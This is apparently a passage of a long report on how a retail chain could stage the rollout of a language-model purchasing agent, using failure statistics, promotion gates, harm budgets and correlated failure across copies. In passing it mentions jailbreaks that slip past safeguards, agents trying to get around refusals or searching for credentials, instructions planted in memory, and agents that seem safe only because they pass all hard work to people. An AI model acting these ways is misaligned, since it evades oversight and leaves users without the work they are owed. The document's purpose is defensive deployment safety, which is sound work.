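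If a mine operator meets these conditions with a driverless truck, Koopman's objection is much weaker. The purchasing agent clearly doesn't meet them, because it depends on a language model, it works in an inbox anyone can write to, and its provider may replace the model at any time. The chain can still calculate a horizon to see how quickly a larger fleet would exceed what its evidence covers, but it should base the decision to expand on something closer to a safety case.

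The chain's safety case might include the claim that no wrong order reaches a supplier. The supporting evidence would include the IT department's test of the login and the buyer's results on the planted drafts. When she misses three of fifteen, that claim is in doubt even though no supplier has received a wrong order.

### When failures come in clusters

Both the 3/n rule and the horizon treat tasks as independent. Bishop and colleagues consider this an acceptable approximation for rare mishaps, but failures can cluster. For example, if the order system starts showing quantities in boxes instead of pieces, the agent might get every order wrong until someone notices.

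A bad agent can look excellent if its failures cluster. For example, an agent might fail in 1% of its tasks over the long run, but in unbroken streaks averaging 1,000 failures, with long good periods in between. It would have a 96% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure, whereas it would almost never do so if its failures were independent.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend conservative Bayesian inference to tests whose results may be correlated. Their model has two unknown numbers: the chance that a task fails, and the chance that it fails if the one before it did. They find that unless an assessor is confident enough before testing, failure-free tests will eventually lower that confidence. A system with a low rate of independent failures should have failed at some point in a very long run of tests, so a clean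 run of that length may mean that the system's failures cluster and it is still between clusters.

In some of their scenarios, a record without failures gives less confidence than one with a few, probably because isolated failures are evidence against clustering. They also identify cases where assuming independence does no harm, so the chain can still use the simple bound in those cases.

The chain can't learn much about clusters from three consecutive weeks. If it instead gave the agent 50 emails a day for twelve weeks, the total would still be 3,000, but the record would cover several month-ends and perhaps a new price list or software update. Copies add another kind of correlation, which needs its own formula.

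### After the environment or the model changes

A company that moves an agent into a new setting can count part of the agent's old record, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. In their example, a self-driving car has operated in a city during autumn and winter, and an assessor wants to know how safe it will be in spring and summer. Difficult conditions make up 14% of the winter scenarios and 9% of the summer ones, which helps justify 90% confidence that the car is no more likely to fail in summer.

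The assessor is also 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in either season, and wants to show that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 in summer. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence in the summer claim is 84.4% with no winter record and about 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios, and further winter driving raises it by less and less.

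A safe record in winter driving is some evidence of safety in summer because summer driving is no riskier. The chain can't use that argument because it wants to move from easy conditions to hard ones, and nobody could seriously claim that mail from strangers is no riskier than mail from twenty long-standing suppliers. When the agent moves to the open inbox, the chain should start counting again from zero, with a buyer approving every draft.

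A new model raises a similar question, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave to future work. According to Bishop and colleagues, the old version's record remains usable if the developer can show convincingly that the new version is at least as safe. Treating that record as the new version's own then at worst underestimates the new version's safety. If the new version is only probably at least as safe, Zhao and colleagues have a method that starts from what the assessor knows about how the failure rates before and after the change are related.

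A new language model may be "at least as safe" as the old one on some kinds of failure but not others. Astra, for example, had fewer serious flags than Sol in OpenAI's simulation, but more flags for searching for credentials. The chain should therefore compare the models separately on wrong orders, leaked prices and attempts to get around a refusal, and rely on the old model's record only where the new model does at least as well. Repeating the whole first wave for each update may be too slow. Koopman and Wagner expect the same difficulty with cars, where repeating full-scale road testing before every software update would probably be impractical.

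### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

So far, every task has counted as either a success or a failure. But a language model can respond differently to the same email, so a harmless draft may have been lucky. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues criticise current safety evaluations for disregarding this. If the model would leak a price in one out of fifty attempts at an email, that email is a warning even if the first draft is fine.

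Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such warnings to predict failures that a test is too small to contain. Most of them work at Anthropic, and Anthropic describes the problem with the example of a jailbreak, a trick to get around a model's safeguards, that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million attempts in real use. The method has four steps:

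1. Collect a sample of queries, for example 1,000.
2. For each query, estimate the probability p that the model gives the unwanted response, either from the model's own output probabilities or by asking it many times.
3. Convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and take the ten highest. Plot each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it, and fit a straight line with slope a and intercept b.
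4. Extend the line. The highest score to expect among n queries is about −(log n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability.

In effect, the method measures how much riskier the worst query in a thousand is than the worst in a hundred, and assumes the trend continues.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasting method with questions that another model had written to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They also forecast how likely a model was to choose an unwanted action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from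 0 to 1, but 0.14 in the cases that need a forecast, where the model hadn't yet favoured the unwanted action in the sample.

An error of a factor of ten is large, but such a forecast can still give an early warning when a count of failures can't. The method assumes that the sample and the later queries come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues tested it on deployments at most a thousand times larger than the sample. They expect it to work for larger deployments but haven't shown this. A forecast also depends heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest.

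A later test was less encouraging. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the method on real user messages marked as toxic to predict the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 messages to predict the highest probability among 2,050, and the forecast was about sixty times too low.

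*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* gives two reasons a forecast can understate the risk. The risk may rise faster among the rarest queries than a straight line predicts, or the sample may lack a rare kind of query that appears later. Random variation usually makes the forecast overstate the risk instead. An earlier version of the paper described this as the typical case and noted that it errs on the safe side, but the results with real messages show that planners can't count on forecasts to overstate the risk.

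One proposed remedy is to train the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. This training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model had to keep a password secret. It also lowered the worst-case risk, so the model didn't become predictable by failing more often. The chain can't retrain its provider's model, but it could ask whether the provider has tested such forecasts on agents that handle mail.

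The chain could also try the original method. The agent would draft a reply to each of the 3,000 emails a hundred times in the disconnected copy of the order system, and the chain would count how often a draft reveals another supplier's price. A forecast for a thousand times as many emails, the largest ratio that Jones and colleagues tested, would cover thirty days of the thousand copies' work. But the sample lacks rare queries such as a fraudster's email, so the forecast would probably be too low for the open inbox. The chain can estimate that risk separately by multiplying the success rate of its test attacks by the number of real attacks it expects there.

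## Deciding when to expand and by how much

The retail chain has a record of 3,000 emails and a rough idea of what it proves. The chain now reaches a gate, where it decides whether that is enough to expand. It wrote down the criteria before it saw the results, as it did with its definitions of failure. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had no such criteria, so nobody could say whether a version had passed.

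### What the chain writes down

The chain's first gate covers a small change, in which the agent would move from twenty hand-picked suppliers to twenty that the chain draws at random. A buyer would still approve every draft.

| Part of the gate | What the chain writes before the first wave |
|---|---|
| Change under review | Twenty suppliers drawn at random replace the hand-picked twenty |
| Minimum exposure | 3,000 emails, including a month-end |
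| Criteria | At most five wrong orders in the drafts; the buyer catches at least 13 of 15 planted errors |
| Events that block promotion | Any serious failure, even if the buyer or the order system stopped it |
| Who decides | The finance director, on the second employee's report; the IT department can refuse |
| Possible decisions | Expand, collect more evidence, or return to narrower permissions |
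| When approval expires | After 3,000 more emails or two months, and at once if anyone changes the model, instructions, tools or permissions |

The minimum exposure keeps the manager from stopping the count early because the results happen to look good. The chain also has to limit how often the agent can try again. An agent that causes a serious failure once in 1,000 emails has a 5% chance of handling 3,000 without one. If the chain rewords the instructions after each failure without fixing the fault, then restarts the count, that agent has a better than one in five chance of passing within five attempts. After a serious failure, the chain should therefore find the cause and require a longer clean record than before.

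The buyer caught twelve of the fifteen planted errors, one fewer than the chain requires before it expands. Twelve and thirteen are statistically almost the same, as the manager can fairly object, but the buyer is also the main safeguard in the next stage, so a better estimate is worth having. The second employee can provide one with little effort by planting another thirty errors within a few weeks. If the chain lowers the requirement to twelve instead, everyone involved learns that the criteria are negotiable.

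### Changing one thing at a time

The chain should change only one of the five things it stages (access, actions, environment, time without review and number of copies) at each gate. A new model counts as a change of its own. If the chain opened the inbox to strangers and let the agent place repeat orders without approval in the same week, and wrong orders doubled, nobody could tell which change was responsible, and the chain would have to withdraw both.

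A sensible order is to widen the environment first, while a buyer still checks everything and a failure does little harm. The next step is to expand permissions, and the last is to increase the number of copies, because every copy will have whatever faults are left.

This approach can miss dangerous combinations. For example, reading strangers' mail and placing orders without approval are each fairly safe alone, but together they would break the Rule of Two. The gate for whichever change comes last has to test the combination, because good results from earlier stages aren't evidence that the combination is safe.

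### A hundred deployments

Published promotion criteria often look stricter than they are. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes four trust tiers for agents that help release software, for example by deciding whether to continue with an update or withdraw it. An agent starts by making recommendations and ends by acting on its own, with continuous auditing and a switch to stop it. The table shows how often an agent would pass if its true rate were five percentage points below the requirement.

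| Promotion | Requirement | Chance that the weaker agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| From recommending to acting with approval | 85% accuracy over 30 decisions | 26% |
| From acting with approval to acting alone within narrow limits | 90% agreement with human approvers over 50 actions | 22% |
| From narrow limits to the highest tier | 95% success over 100 deployments | 6% |

The highest tier also requires zero policy violations in those 100 deployments, but by the zero-failure bound, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3%. An agent that breaks policy in 1% of deployments would pass 37% of the time. A company would need about 3,000 deployments without a violation to lower the bound to 0.1%, which would take 300 days at ten deployments a day.

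A 3% violation rate may be acceptable when the agent adjusts a setting that anyone can reverse in seconds, but not when a violation exposes customers' data. Baqar and colleagues use the same numbers for every kind of action at a given tier. Their eight-week case study provides no evidence about the highest tier because it stopped one tier below, and they describe its results as anonymised or simulated.

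Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, account for sample size. They tested software that lands a simulated aircraft and required a true success rate of at least 95%. After each landing, they calculated the probability that the software met this requirement. They approved the software if that probability reached 95%, rejected it if the probability fell to 5%, and otherwise continued testing, with a minimum of 30 landings and a maximum of 100.

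Nine of the twelve controllers were rejected within 32 landings, one was approved, and two were still undecided after 100. One of the undecided controllers had landed safely 95.7% of the time, but the probability that it met the requirement was 57%. By the same calculation, an agent that succeeds in 95 of 100 deployments has a 39% probability of having a true success rate of at least 95%. It would need 99 successes to be approved.

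Jiang and Yang chose the limits of 30 and 100 for illustration. They assume independent landings under fixed conditions, and they haven't measured how often their rule would approve a bad controller. The option to continue testing is still worth copying, because a manager who can only pass or fail an agent will be tempted to pass a borderline one.

### Controls instead of counts

Sure (2026), in *CAGE-1*, pays more attention to what would stop an agent from doing harm. His framework for company agents has five readiness levels:

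- Level 0: the agent runs only in a sandbox, an isolated test environment.
- Level 1: it finds and summarises approved information.
- Level 2: it prepares actions, and a person approves them.
- Level 3: it carries out limited actions within set boundaries.
- Level 4: it carries out whole approved workflows under continuous monitoring, and the company can reconstruct its decisions.

The chain's first wave is at level 2, and an agent that places small repeat orders alone would be at level 3.

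Reviewers also score twelve areas from 0 to 4, including authority, tool safety and behaviour after a failure. A control that depends on a person scores 1, and one that software enforces while the agent runs scores 3. Sure calls for at least a 3 in every high-risk area before an agent goes into production, and more evidence for agents that could do more harm. The chain's restricted login would score 3, but its protection against leaked prices would score only 1 because it relies on the buyer to notice them.

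One of his examples is easy to turn into a test. An agent prepares a payment of $75,000, but company policy requires a second approval above $50,000, so the software should hold the payment. The tester then adds the approval and repeats the request, which should now go through. Passing both steps shows that the control blocks the payment only when the approval is missing. The chain could run the same test with a €600 order when the agent's limit is €500.

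Sure gives no failure rates or minimum exposure for moving up a level, and his cases are illustrations. An agent with excellent controls could still choose the wrong item in one order out of twenty, as long as each order was within its limit. The chain therefore needs both tested controls and a long enough record before it moves an agent up a level.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo combines the two. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe the twelve criteria that the company uses to approve a new version of its self-driving system. Six mainly concern how the car drives:

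- how well it avoids collisions that other road users set up;
- its predicted collision rate, compared with that of human drivers;
- how often it stops improperly, gets stranded or drives too slowly;
- whether it obeys traffic rules;
- how it behaves around pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people;
- how it handles situations that could cause severe injuries.

The other six mainly concern the work around the car. They cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, checking requirements, reviewing bugs by their worst plausible consequence, tracking unresolved risks, and the ability to monitor and suspend the service.

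The criterion on improper stops is easy to overlook when planning for agents. A purchasing agent that passes every difficult email to a buyer will cause few wrong orders, but suppliers may wait days for an answer. If the gate counts only harmful actions, the chain can promote an agent that is safe mainly because it does little.

Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation. The expert responsible for each method proposes its targets and later reports the results. A committee of senior leaders turns the reports into a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. Each approval covers one configuration of hardware and software for one use. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company repeats the analysis for safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle platforms.

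The board also decides how to release the new version. It can exclude dense fog, introduce the version gradually, limit total mileage and divide the permitted miles unevenly between cities. The mileage limit matters most for agents, because it caps total exposure no matter how many vehicles are running. For the same reason, the chain's approval expires after a set number of emails, even if its end date hasn't arrived.

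At Waymo, no criterion automatically outweighs the others, and one failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked releases. This lets experts consider evidence that doesn't fit a formula, but it also makes it easier for an impatient executive to argue for a release. A separate team tests the reasoning behind the process, but that team also works for Waymo. Favarò and colleagues omit the numerical targets, so outsiders can't use their account to check whether a release met them. The chain has less expertise to draw on, so it should keep a few events that always block promotion and use judgement for the rest.

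### A budget for harm

A gate also has to set the size of the next stage. The zero-failure bound gives a first limit: after n tasks without a serious failure, a stage with r times as many tasks could contain up to about 3r serious failures. If the next stage has twice as many tasks as the record so far, the chain can consider whether it could cope with about six.

For frequent, smaller harms, Li and colleagues offer a more exact method. Their phased-release algorithm works as follows:

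1. Before the release, set a total budget B for losses and a tolerated probability δ of exceeding it.
2. Give each stage a share of δ. With three equal stages and δ = 5%, each share is 1 − 0.95^(1/3), or about 1.7%.
3. Before each stage, estimate from the results so far how much of the budget is left and what the next group is likely to cost.
4. Choose the largest group for which the probability of exceeding the budget is no higher than the stage's share.
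5. Run the stage, update the estimates and repeat. If even the smallest group is too risky, stop.

Suppose the chain later lets the agent send delivery answers without approval to randomly chosen suppliers. Some answers are wrong, and staff spend time and money correcting them. The chain sets B at €10,000 and δ at 5%. In a trial of 400 answers, the average cost was €1 per answer. The standard deviation was €10, because most answers cost nothing and a few cost a lot.

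In a simplified version of the algorithm, the next group can contain m answers if

m × c + 2.12 × σ × √(m + m²/n) ≤ the budget left

where c is the average cost so far, σ is the standard deviation and n is the number of answers already observed. The first term is the expected cost. The second is a safety margin for bad luck within the group and for error in the estimated average. The factor 2.12 comes from the normal distribution, which exceeds its mean by that many standard deviations 1.7% of the time. The table keeps σ at €10 and rounds each group down to the nearest fifty.

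| Stage | Average cost so far | Budget left | Largest group | What the stage then costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1.00 | €10,000 | 4,750 answers | €1,900 |
| 2 | €0.45 | €8,100 | 9,950 answers | €6,965 |
| 3 | €0.61 | €1,135 | 800 answers | |

The first stage goes better than the trial, so the second can be about twice as large. Then the cost per answer rises to €0.70, perhaps because suppliers change their delivery schedules, and the third group shrinks to 800. The chain can now find the cause, approve a new budget or stop.

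The formula also shows how large a budget a less careful plan would need. If the manager wanted to go straight from the 400 trial answers to 100,000 in one day, the chain would need about €206,000 to keep the same 1.7% risk. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison with a six-stage release at LinkedIn, using simulated individual data. LinkedIn's staff had set no budget, but their schedule roughly matched the one the algorithm recommends when part of a budget is reserved for later stages.

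The original algorithm measures cost against what would have happened under the old version, so it keeps some users on the old version for comparison and never gives the new version to more than half of users. The chain should likewise leave some suppliers with the buyers. If complaints rise in both groups, the agent probably isn't the cause.

### Where the budget misleads

Li and colleagues tested their algorithm in simulations that allowed a 5% chance of exceeding the loss budget. In four kinds of release, losses exceeded the budget only about 1.2% of the time. In a fifth, the update became more harmful at every stage, and the risk exceeded the tolerance because the algorithm relied on the earlier, better results. An agent that deals first with friendly suppliers and later with fraudsters could follow the same pattern.

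Harm can also surface late. Suppose suppliers dispute invoices a month later, so the chain knows only a third of stage 2's costs when it plans stage 3. It would think it had €5,778 left, and the formula would allow 9,950 more answers instead of 800. At the true average cost, those answers would cost about €6,100, but only €1,135 was actually left. The chain should wait until most complaints have had time to arrive, or add an estimate for the missing ones.

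A single event can exceed the whole budget. A fraudulent payment of €80,000 would cost eight times what the chain had set aside, but an estimated average and standard deviation based on 400 ordinary answers would not reflect that possibility. The chain has to prevent such events by restricting the agent's permissions. It should also count harm separately from savings. In the original algorithm, gains offset losses, so time saved on a thousand emails could cancel out the harm from a leaked price, even though the supplier whose price leaked gained nothing.

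The method also relies on the assumption that units don't interfere with each other, which copies of an agent can break.

### The cost of waiting

Expanding slowly costs money. Suppose the agent would save buyers one minute on each of the 200,000 emails that arrive daily. At €30 an hour, that is €100,000 a day, so if the agent is good enough, every working week of delay wastes half a million euros. People can also be dangerously slow. Baqar and colleagues mention a faulty release that took two hours to withdraw because of manual delays, and an agent with permission to withdraw it might have acted sooner.

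Expanding early could easily cost more than it saves. After 3,000 clean emails, the rate of serious failures could still be as high as 0.1%, or 200 a day at full scale. At that rate, the harm would exceed the savings if a serious failure cost more than €500 on average. The true rate may be far lower, and an intermediate stage is a good way to find out. Ten copies, with ten buyers checking their drafts, would handle 30,000 emails in fifteen working days. If there were no serious failures, the upper bound would fall to 20 a day at full scale.

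The chain bears the losses from delay, while suppliers bear much of the harm from a leaked price or a mistaken order, so a calculation based on the chain's own accounts will favour expanding quickly. The chain can also wait now and expand next month, but it can't undo a leak once a competitor has read the price.

Commercial pressure mostly pushes the same way, because managers see the buyers' wages every month and never see the failures that a delay prevented. But fear of blame can also make managers too cautious. If the finance director approves the expansion and a price leaks, everyone will know who approved it, whereas nobody is likely to be blamed for a rollout that takes a year longer than it should.

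Early caution can make the whole release faster. Li and colleagues simulated an update that was harmful at first and improved over time. Holding back part of the budget at the start sped up the release, because some of the budget was left when the update became useful.

The chain can lose less by waiting if it lets the agent answer delivery questions while buyers keep handling repeat orders. It should also set a deadline for each decision. If the evidence is still inconclusive by then, the finance director must either pay for a longer test or accept that the agent will only write drafts for now.

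## Why copies of one agent fail together

The chain plans to increase the number of copies last, from ten to a thousand. Even if the ten copies have handled 30,000 emails without a serious failure by then, they may have a fault that those emails didn't expose. If so, a thousand copies can make the same mistake on the same morning.

### What the chain copies

An agent includes tools and memory as well as a model, so the rollout plan has to specify what each copy gets. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) recommends authorising all of these together.

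| Part | Is it the same in every copy? | What the copies then share |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Always | The model's blind spots |
| Instructions | Usually | Any sentence that the model misreads |
| Tools | Usually | A price lookup that returns old prices, for example |
| Credentials | The chain decides | With one login for all, a log that can't show which copy acted |
| Memory | The chain decides | Everything the first agent wrote down, right or wrong |

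The hardest decision is whether to copy the first agent's memory. Over several weeks that agent may have saved useful notes, for instance that one supplier counts screws in boxes of 200. A fresh copy starts without those notes, so it may make mistakes on orders that the first agent got right, and the first agent's good record doesn't fully apply to it. A full copy has the notes, but it also inherits any outdated delivery address and any instruction that a fraudster planted in them.

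An employee should therefore read the notes before the chain copies anything. She can move the correct ones into a read-only file shared by every copy and delete the rest. This creates a new configuration, so the chain should test it by replaying some of its archived emails before starting more copies.

### The same average with a different worst day

A fleet of a thousand copies, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day, averages ten failures a day. If the copies fail independently, the daily number will nearly always be between three and twenty. If a single shared cause makes them all fail, there will be no failures on 99 days out of 100 and a thousand on the remaining day. A manager who looks only at the average can't tell these two cases apart.

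The difference matters when harm grows faster than the number of failures. Suppose each failure is one wrong order, the buyers can cancel fifty a day before dispatch, and each further wrong order costs €500. The independent fleet practically never places more than fifty wrong orders a day, so the only loss is the buyers' time. The fleet with the shared cause has 950 uncancelled orders on its bad day, which cost €475,000, or €4,750 a day on average.

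Shared failures also undermine backups. If a second agent checks the first and each independently misses 1% of errors, together they miss 0.01%. If the second agent is a copy that misses exactly the same errors, together they still miss 1%, because the copy catches nothing the first agent missed.

Correlated failure, in which systems tend to fail together because they share a cause, is sometimes better than independent failure. If one leaked price list does as much damage as a thousand leaks of the same list, the expected harm depends on the chance that at least one copy fails. That chance is 1% a day with a shared cause and over 99.99% with independent failures. A planner therefore needs to know how the harm grows with the number of failures before deciding that correlated failure is worse.

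### How many independent trials a fleet is worth

Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two copies. It is 0 if one copy's failure says nothing about the other's, and 1 if the two always succeed or fail together. When n outcomes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of m independent outcomes has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent trials:

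m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. They need it because people in the same household or village tend to give similar answers.

| Copies | Effective number at ρ = 0.01 | Effective number at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10.0 |

The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many copies the chain adds. At ρ = 0.1, a thousand copies that each do one task provide about as much information on the failure rate as ten independent trials, and going from a thousand to ten thousand adds almost nothing.

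The chain can estimate the design effect from its ordinary mistakes. Its ten copies write 2,000 drafts a day, of which about two contain a wrong order. If wrong orders are independent, the variance of the daily count should also be about two. If the variance is six, because the mistakes bunch on a few bad days, the design effect is three, and the 30,000 drafts from fifteen days give only as much information as roughly 10,000 independent ones. This takes a correlation of only 0.001, which would barely change the variance in a group of ten drafts but triples it in a group of 2,000. Fifteen days give a rough estimate at best, and a record without serious failures can't show how serious failures would bunch.

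Ten copies in one inbox also all work during the same fifteen days, so the number of emails they handle grows much faster than the variety of those emails. Spreading the emails over several months helps, as it does with a single agent, and the chain can also assign the copies to different kinds of supplier.

The correlation between copies' failures doesn't determine how bad the worst day is. In a simple model from *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), agents share a single outcome with probability ρ and are otherwise independent. With ρ at 0.1 and a failure chance of 1%, all copies in a fleet of a thousand fail together about one day in a thousand. A second fleet of the same size could have no failures on most days, but on one day in eleven each copy independently has an 11% chance of failing. Its average failure rate and correlation are almost the same as the first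 fleet's, but it loses about 110 copies on a bad day.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that, for groups of three or more models, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often the whole group fails at once. The planner has to look for things that could stop every copy together, and can't infer them from a single number.

### Copies on the same task

Copies of a language model can share errors even though the model may answer the same email differently each time. In an experiment in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities, and each model ran several times on each question. The random deviations of two runs were practically uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But each question also had an error common to all the runs, and averaging more runs doesn't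 remove it.

Copies of one agent can fail on the same inputs even when each copy samples its answer independently. If a supplier writes "2 × 12" in its orders and each copy has a 60% chance of misreading it as two pieces, the failures will all occur on that supplier's emails. A majority vote among a thousand copies would almost certainly choose the wrong reading.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. The study paired agents on 18,000 tasks and scored them with fixed rules. In 6,000 of the tasks, both agents ran the same small open model. The first failed 39.4% of the time and the second 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. At least one agent failed on 2,418 tasks, and both failed on 2,177 of those, or 90%.

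Part of that overlap could come from the first agent handing its work to the second, since a bad handoff can spoil everything after it. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also ran pairs that never saw each other's work, and the overlap was still 83 to 85%. The model was small and failed on more than a third of its tasks, so the figure may not apply to a strong model's rare failures. The result is still a good reason not to let a copy of the purchasing agent check the purchasing agent's orders.

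In normal operation the chain's copies work on different emails, so they fail together only if something affects many emails at once. For example, a widely used invoicing program might switch its date format from day first to month first. Every copy that reads an invoice from that program could then book the wrong delivery date.

### Different models share errors too

A company could try to avoid this problem by using several models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measures how often different models make the same mistakes. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random guessing among the wrong answers would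 give 13% and 33%, respectively.

Models from the same company and models with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. One likely reason is that developers train on much of the same text. If that continues, the most accurate models, which a company would most like to combine, will add the least to each other.

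Later studies mostly agree, though they measure different things. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a vote can't be used to identify which one. Chen gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, over twice the rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models. That figure depends on only 17 problems.

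People's mistakes are more independent than those of AI models, at least when they forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Correlations were lower, between 0.38 and 0.65, among the five models that solved everyday calculations for *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025).

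Some of this overlap arises because certain questions are hard for every model. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a working paper, examined 27,842 test items. The typical agreement between two models was 0.50 on a scale that corrects for chance, but the remaining correlation was about zero after an adjustment for each item's difficulty. This suggests that most of the overlap doesn't come from a hidden defect the models share. A backup that fails on the same email as the first agent is no use whatever the cause, but the cause does affect the remedy. When an email is hard for every model, the remedy is to ask the supplier what it meant, because a second model won't help.

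A shared input can also make different models fail together. In *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, another working paper from 2026, Zinner gave eight AI services damaged records to repair. The average failure rate was about the same whether each service got its own version of the damage (59.2%) or all eight got the same version (59.9%). But the share of records that all eight failed to repair rose from 4.6% with separate versions to 7.0% with the shared one. This result is only suggestive, because the study has not been peer reviewed and did not meet its own standard for confirmation.

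All these experiments use test questions or artificial tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that evidence of correlated failure among agents in actual use "remains limited". Planners who want a case involving millions of real machines have to look at ordinary software.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company updates the software with small files of detection rules. On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, it released one of these files in a routine update. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, more than 8 million Windows systems began restarting over and over.

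The fault had been there since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new type of rule had 21 fields, but the software supplied values for only 20. Nobody noticed, because every rule until then accepted anything in the last field, so the software never tried to read it. The July file contained a rule that required a particular value there. When the software tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed.

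The flawed rule type had passed validation and a stress test, and had gone through several successful releases to customers. Each release ran on many machines, but none of the machines used the 21st field, so those runs provided no evidence about it. Similarly, if none of the purchasing agent's 30,000 clean emails contains an order in a foreign currency, for example, they provide no evidence about how the agent handles one.

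CrowdStrike concluded that it should release each rule file in stages, pausing between stages to check for problems, and it gave customers more control over when they receive the files. A staged release would have worked well here because the first machines would have crashed almost immediately, but it works less well for a fault that appears only at month-end.

The file that caused the crashes was configuration data and contained no new program code. Rewording an agent's instructions looks just as minor and can reach every copy just as fast, so the chain should try each change on a few copies first.

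The variety of operating systems in use limited the damage. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, computers running Linux or macOS didn't use the file and kept working. An airline with a few Linux machines at its check-in desks would have had working computers to fall back on. Repairs took longer than the failure did, and about 99% of the Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the failure.

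### The theory of monoculture

Farmers who plant a single variety of potato, a monoculture, can lose the whole crop to one disease. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The obvious danger is a sudden shock, such as a new file format or a new attack, but *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can be harmful even without one.

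Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm that ranks them more accurately. If both use the algorithm, they get the same list with the same mistakes, and the firm that hires second has to take the next name. If the second firm made its own list, it might spot somebody the algorithm had underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, an algorithm can be more accurate than the staff and still leave both firms worse off than if neither used it, even though each firm does best to use it whatever the other does. The effect disappears if the algorithm is good enough, since a perfect ranking would give the firms the two best candidates.

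If two departments of the chain each need a new supplier and both ask copies of the same agent, they could mistake one opinion for two independent ones.

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, are more concerned with large losses in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). An insurer can cover many houses against fire because few burn at once, and each additional house makes the average loss more predictable. Adding houses doesn't make flood insurance in a single valley safer, because one flood can damage them all. In Nagaraj and Lee's risk model, agents that share an AI model are like the houses in the valley, and part of the risk per agent remains however large the fleet grows. They conclude that monitoring can't remove this part, and that the only ways to do so are to prevent the harmful action or depend less on one AI model.

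That conclusion is stronger than the argument for it. It covers irreversible actions, and the model assumes that no review can intercept them. That assumption is false if the chain holds every email in the outbox until a monitor has read it. The paper's numbers are also illustrative and don't come from real deployments. The advice on prevention is sound for actions that can't be stopped in time, and the chain already follows it by never letting the agent change bank details.

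### What identical copies make easier

If one human clerk handles 3,000 emails without a serious mistake, the chain learns a lot about her but very little about the next clerk. It would need three million emails to know a thousand clerks equally well. But copies with the same model, instructions, tools and notes have the same tendencies, so the first wave's record is evidence about all of them as long as their work is similar.

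The drawback is that if the chain misjudges one copy, it misjudges all of them. With a thousand clerks, it will overestimate how careful some are and underestimate others, so the average will be close to what it expected.

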